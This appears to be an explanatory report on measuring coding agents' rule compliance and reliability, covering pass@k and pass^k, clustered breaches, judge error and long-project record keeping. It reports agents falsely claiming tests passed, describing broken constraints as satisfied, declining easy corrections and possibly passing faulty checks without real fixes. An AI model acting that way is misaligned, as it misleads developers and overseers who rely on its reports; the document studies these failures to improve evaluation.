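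The remaining 25 runs do not show that the agent was unable to do the task. An agent may decline to make a correction it could easily make, as GPT-5.5 did in RepoComplianceBench.

The team can read the logs of the other 25 runs. If the agent tried to remove the import and broke the button each time, it may be unable to do the task, provided someone has built a compliant button to show that it's possible. If the agent replied that its import was acceptable, the run doesn't show whether it could have complied. Until the team has sorted these cases, it can conclude only that the agent was able to do the task in at least 75 of the 100 runs.

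Having a model read each failure and assign a cause takes less work than rerunning the agent, but a rerun gives better evidence of whether the agent could have complied. Zhu and colleagues used a model to label 20,726 failures, and it attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 21.9% to giving it low priority and 5.2% to limited capability. The model inferred these causes from the constraint and the judge's reasoning, and the researchers warn that the labels do not establish causes.

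### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated trials provide another way to separate ability from reliability. Researchers who test code generation have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the estimates are:

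pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent produces a working, compliant button in six of eight trials. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of those contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, any four trials include at least two successes.

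The high pass@4 is evidence that the agent can build the button within the rules, and the low pass^4 means that it often doesn't. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that, with three trials per task, coding agents scored two to three times lower when all three had to succeed than when one was enough.

Neither measure shows whether the agent broke a rule or produced faulty software in the failed trials, so a team should calculate each measure twice, once for working software and once for compliance.

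The two measures also distinguish agents with the same average compliance rate. One agent might always follow a rule on half the tasks and never on the rest, while another follows it half the time on every task. Both have a compliance rate of 50%, but the first has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%, while the second has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. The tasks the first agent fails need a closer look, because the rule may be missing or too hard to satisfy there. The second agent has shown that it can comply on nearly every task.

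Real agents show a mixture of these patterns. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

### Two hundred changes in a row

Even an agent that follows the rules in 99% of its changes will break a rule in two of every 200 changes, on average. If breaches are independent, its chance of making 200 clean changes in a row is only about 13% (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134).

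In practice, breaches often occur in clusters. Suppose ten projects each make 200 changes. In one project, the harness fails to load the rule and the agent breaks it in 10% of changes, while the other nine have no breaches. The average compliance rate is still 99%, but all of the roughly 20 breaches are in one project. One breach can also lead to more when later agents copy it. If compliance declines during a session, a rate measured early will overstate compliance for the rest.

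For the same reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents. If one agent misses 1% of breaches and a second agent with the same miss rate reviews its work, multiplying the two rates gives one missed breach in 10,000. But two copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so the true figure may be much closer to one in 100.

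Clustering also makes trends look more certain than they are. Pan and colleagues examined how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but after accounting for clustering, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. They recommend recording how much work an AI agent did, in hours or tool calls, just as mileage is recorded for cars.

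### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses 12 metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability. The researchers tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The agents attempted each task five times, and the researchers also reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail.

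| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, with similar actions and costs | Low for all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools, formats or wording change | Good with tool failures, but uneven with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
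| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how seriously | Fewer violations in recent models, and few severe ones |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never makes mistakes would be reliable, but argue that current models are far from that point. Until then, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in reliability, because one may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably.

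The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. The overall reliability score excludes it because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Better models may have improved in safety partly because they are better at arithmetic. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of exact arithmetic. A model that gets better at arithmetic will therefore score higher on compliance even if it is no more willing to follow rules.

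Neither benchmark tests software engineering, and the researchers used only one harness for each. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications, suggests that at least one newer model gives steadier results. Over three complete runs, the standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's overall grade was 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Results on individual applications can still vary between runs when the overall grade is steady.

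### What each way of checking misses

The results also depend on how the team decides that an agent broke a rule.

| Method | Works well for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Script that reads commits or logs | Which commands ran, in what order, and which files changed | Anything absent from the record, and the meaning of an action |
| Static check | Imports, names and file locations | How the agent worked, and workarounds that avoid the forbidden pattern |
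| Model judge | Quality of tests, explanations and reports | Partly met requirements, steps in the wrong order and promises without action |
| Human reviewer | Design, and whether a rule makes sense in context | Steps that leave no trace in the code, and breaches in changes nobody has time to read |

A script or static check gives the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong. In the commit study by Voria et al., more than a quarter of the sampled scripts did not test what the instruction required. A check of the final result can also miss a rule the agent broke along the way. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and Yao et al. acknowledge that it could pass an agent that processed a return without the customer's required confirmation.

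Model judges can assess more kinds of rules but make more varied mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had five senior engineers label 480 checklist items, and the model judge matched the engineers' majority label on 89.4% of them. The judge did worst on rules about the order of steps and on conflicts between requirements. It sometimes passed an agent that had met only part of a requirement, or that had acknowledged a rule in its report without following it.

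Changing the judge model can change the results. In *Harness-IF*, a second judge agreed with the original on only 62.1% of 116 verdicts. An earlier version of the original judge agreed with people on 69.0% of a larger set.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a high compliance rate. If an agent follows a rule in 95% of runs and the judge correctly labels 90% of both compliant and non-compliant runs, the measured rate will be 86%. The distortion is worse for pass^k, which requires the agent to comply in all k runs. If the judge's errors are independent, an agent that never breaks the rule will have a measured pass^4 of only 66% (0.9^4).

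People also disagree. The five engineers' agreement was 0.83, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had previously merged. Reviewers who see only a pull request also can't tell whether the agent ran a required test. Yang and colleagues note that a ticked checkbox may be the reviewers' only evidence.

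A team can use programs to check rules that leave clear evidence, use a model judge to check the rest, and have people label a sample of both. It should first test each method on changes that follow the rule, changes that break it and changes to which it doesn't apply. The final score should come from a different check than the one that gives the agent feedback. Otherwise, an agent could pass a faulty check and be counted as having fixed a violation when it hasn't. The ContextCov experiment has this weakness.

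### What to record in a long project

Most of these tests end after one task. In *EvoWeb*, the repository and conversation carry over through ten successive requests, so breaking a rule early can affect later work. A test of a long project would need many more changes, and it should record four things for each rule, because a single compliance rate at the end would hide most of what happened.

The team should record **the change at which the rule first failed**, counting only changes to which the rule applied. If the agent followed the rule in all 150 of them, the team should record "no failure in 150 changes", since the next one might have failed. The team should also log each context compaction and each update to the model, harness or instructions, to see whether failures follow them. After a correction, the team should check whether the agent keeps following the rule. *AgentHabit* (2026),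 a study of everyday tasks, counts a constraint as recovered only if the agent retains it after the reminder.

The strictest score that Zhu and colleagues use treats omitting an item from a report the same as breaking an interface that other programs depend on. Rabanser and colleagues instead weight violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A team should set its own weights before it sees the results, so that it can't adjust them to favour a particular model.

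The team can measure how hard a breach is to repair by the time a person needs to fix it and the cost of any further agent runs. It should estimate both when the breach occurs and again at the end of the project. Replacing one database import may take minutes on the first day and much longer once 50 other functions depend on it.

To establish whether an agent reported a breach, the team has to compare the agent's report with the log, because Yang and colleagues found agents writing that all tests had passed when the log contained no matching test run. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 27.6% of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work also involved a broken constraint that the agent had described as satisfied. The record should therefore show whether the agent admitted the breach, omitted it, or claimed to have complied. A developer can fix an admitted breach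 the same day, but if the agent claimed to have complied, the developer may not look for the breach until something built on it fails.
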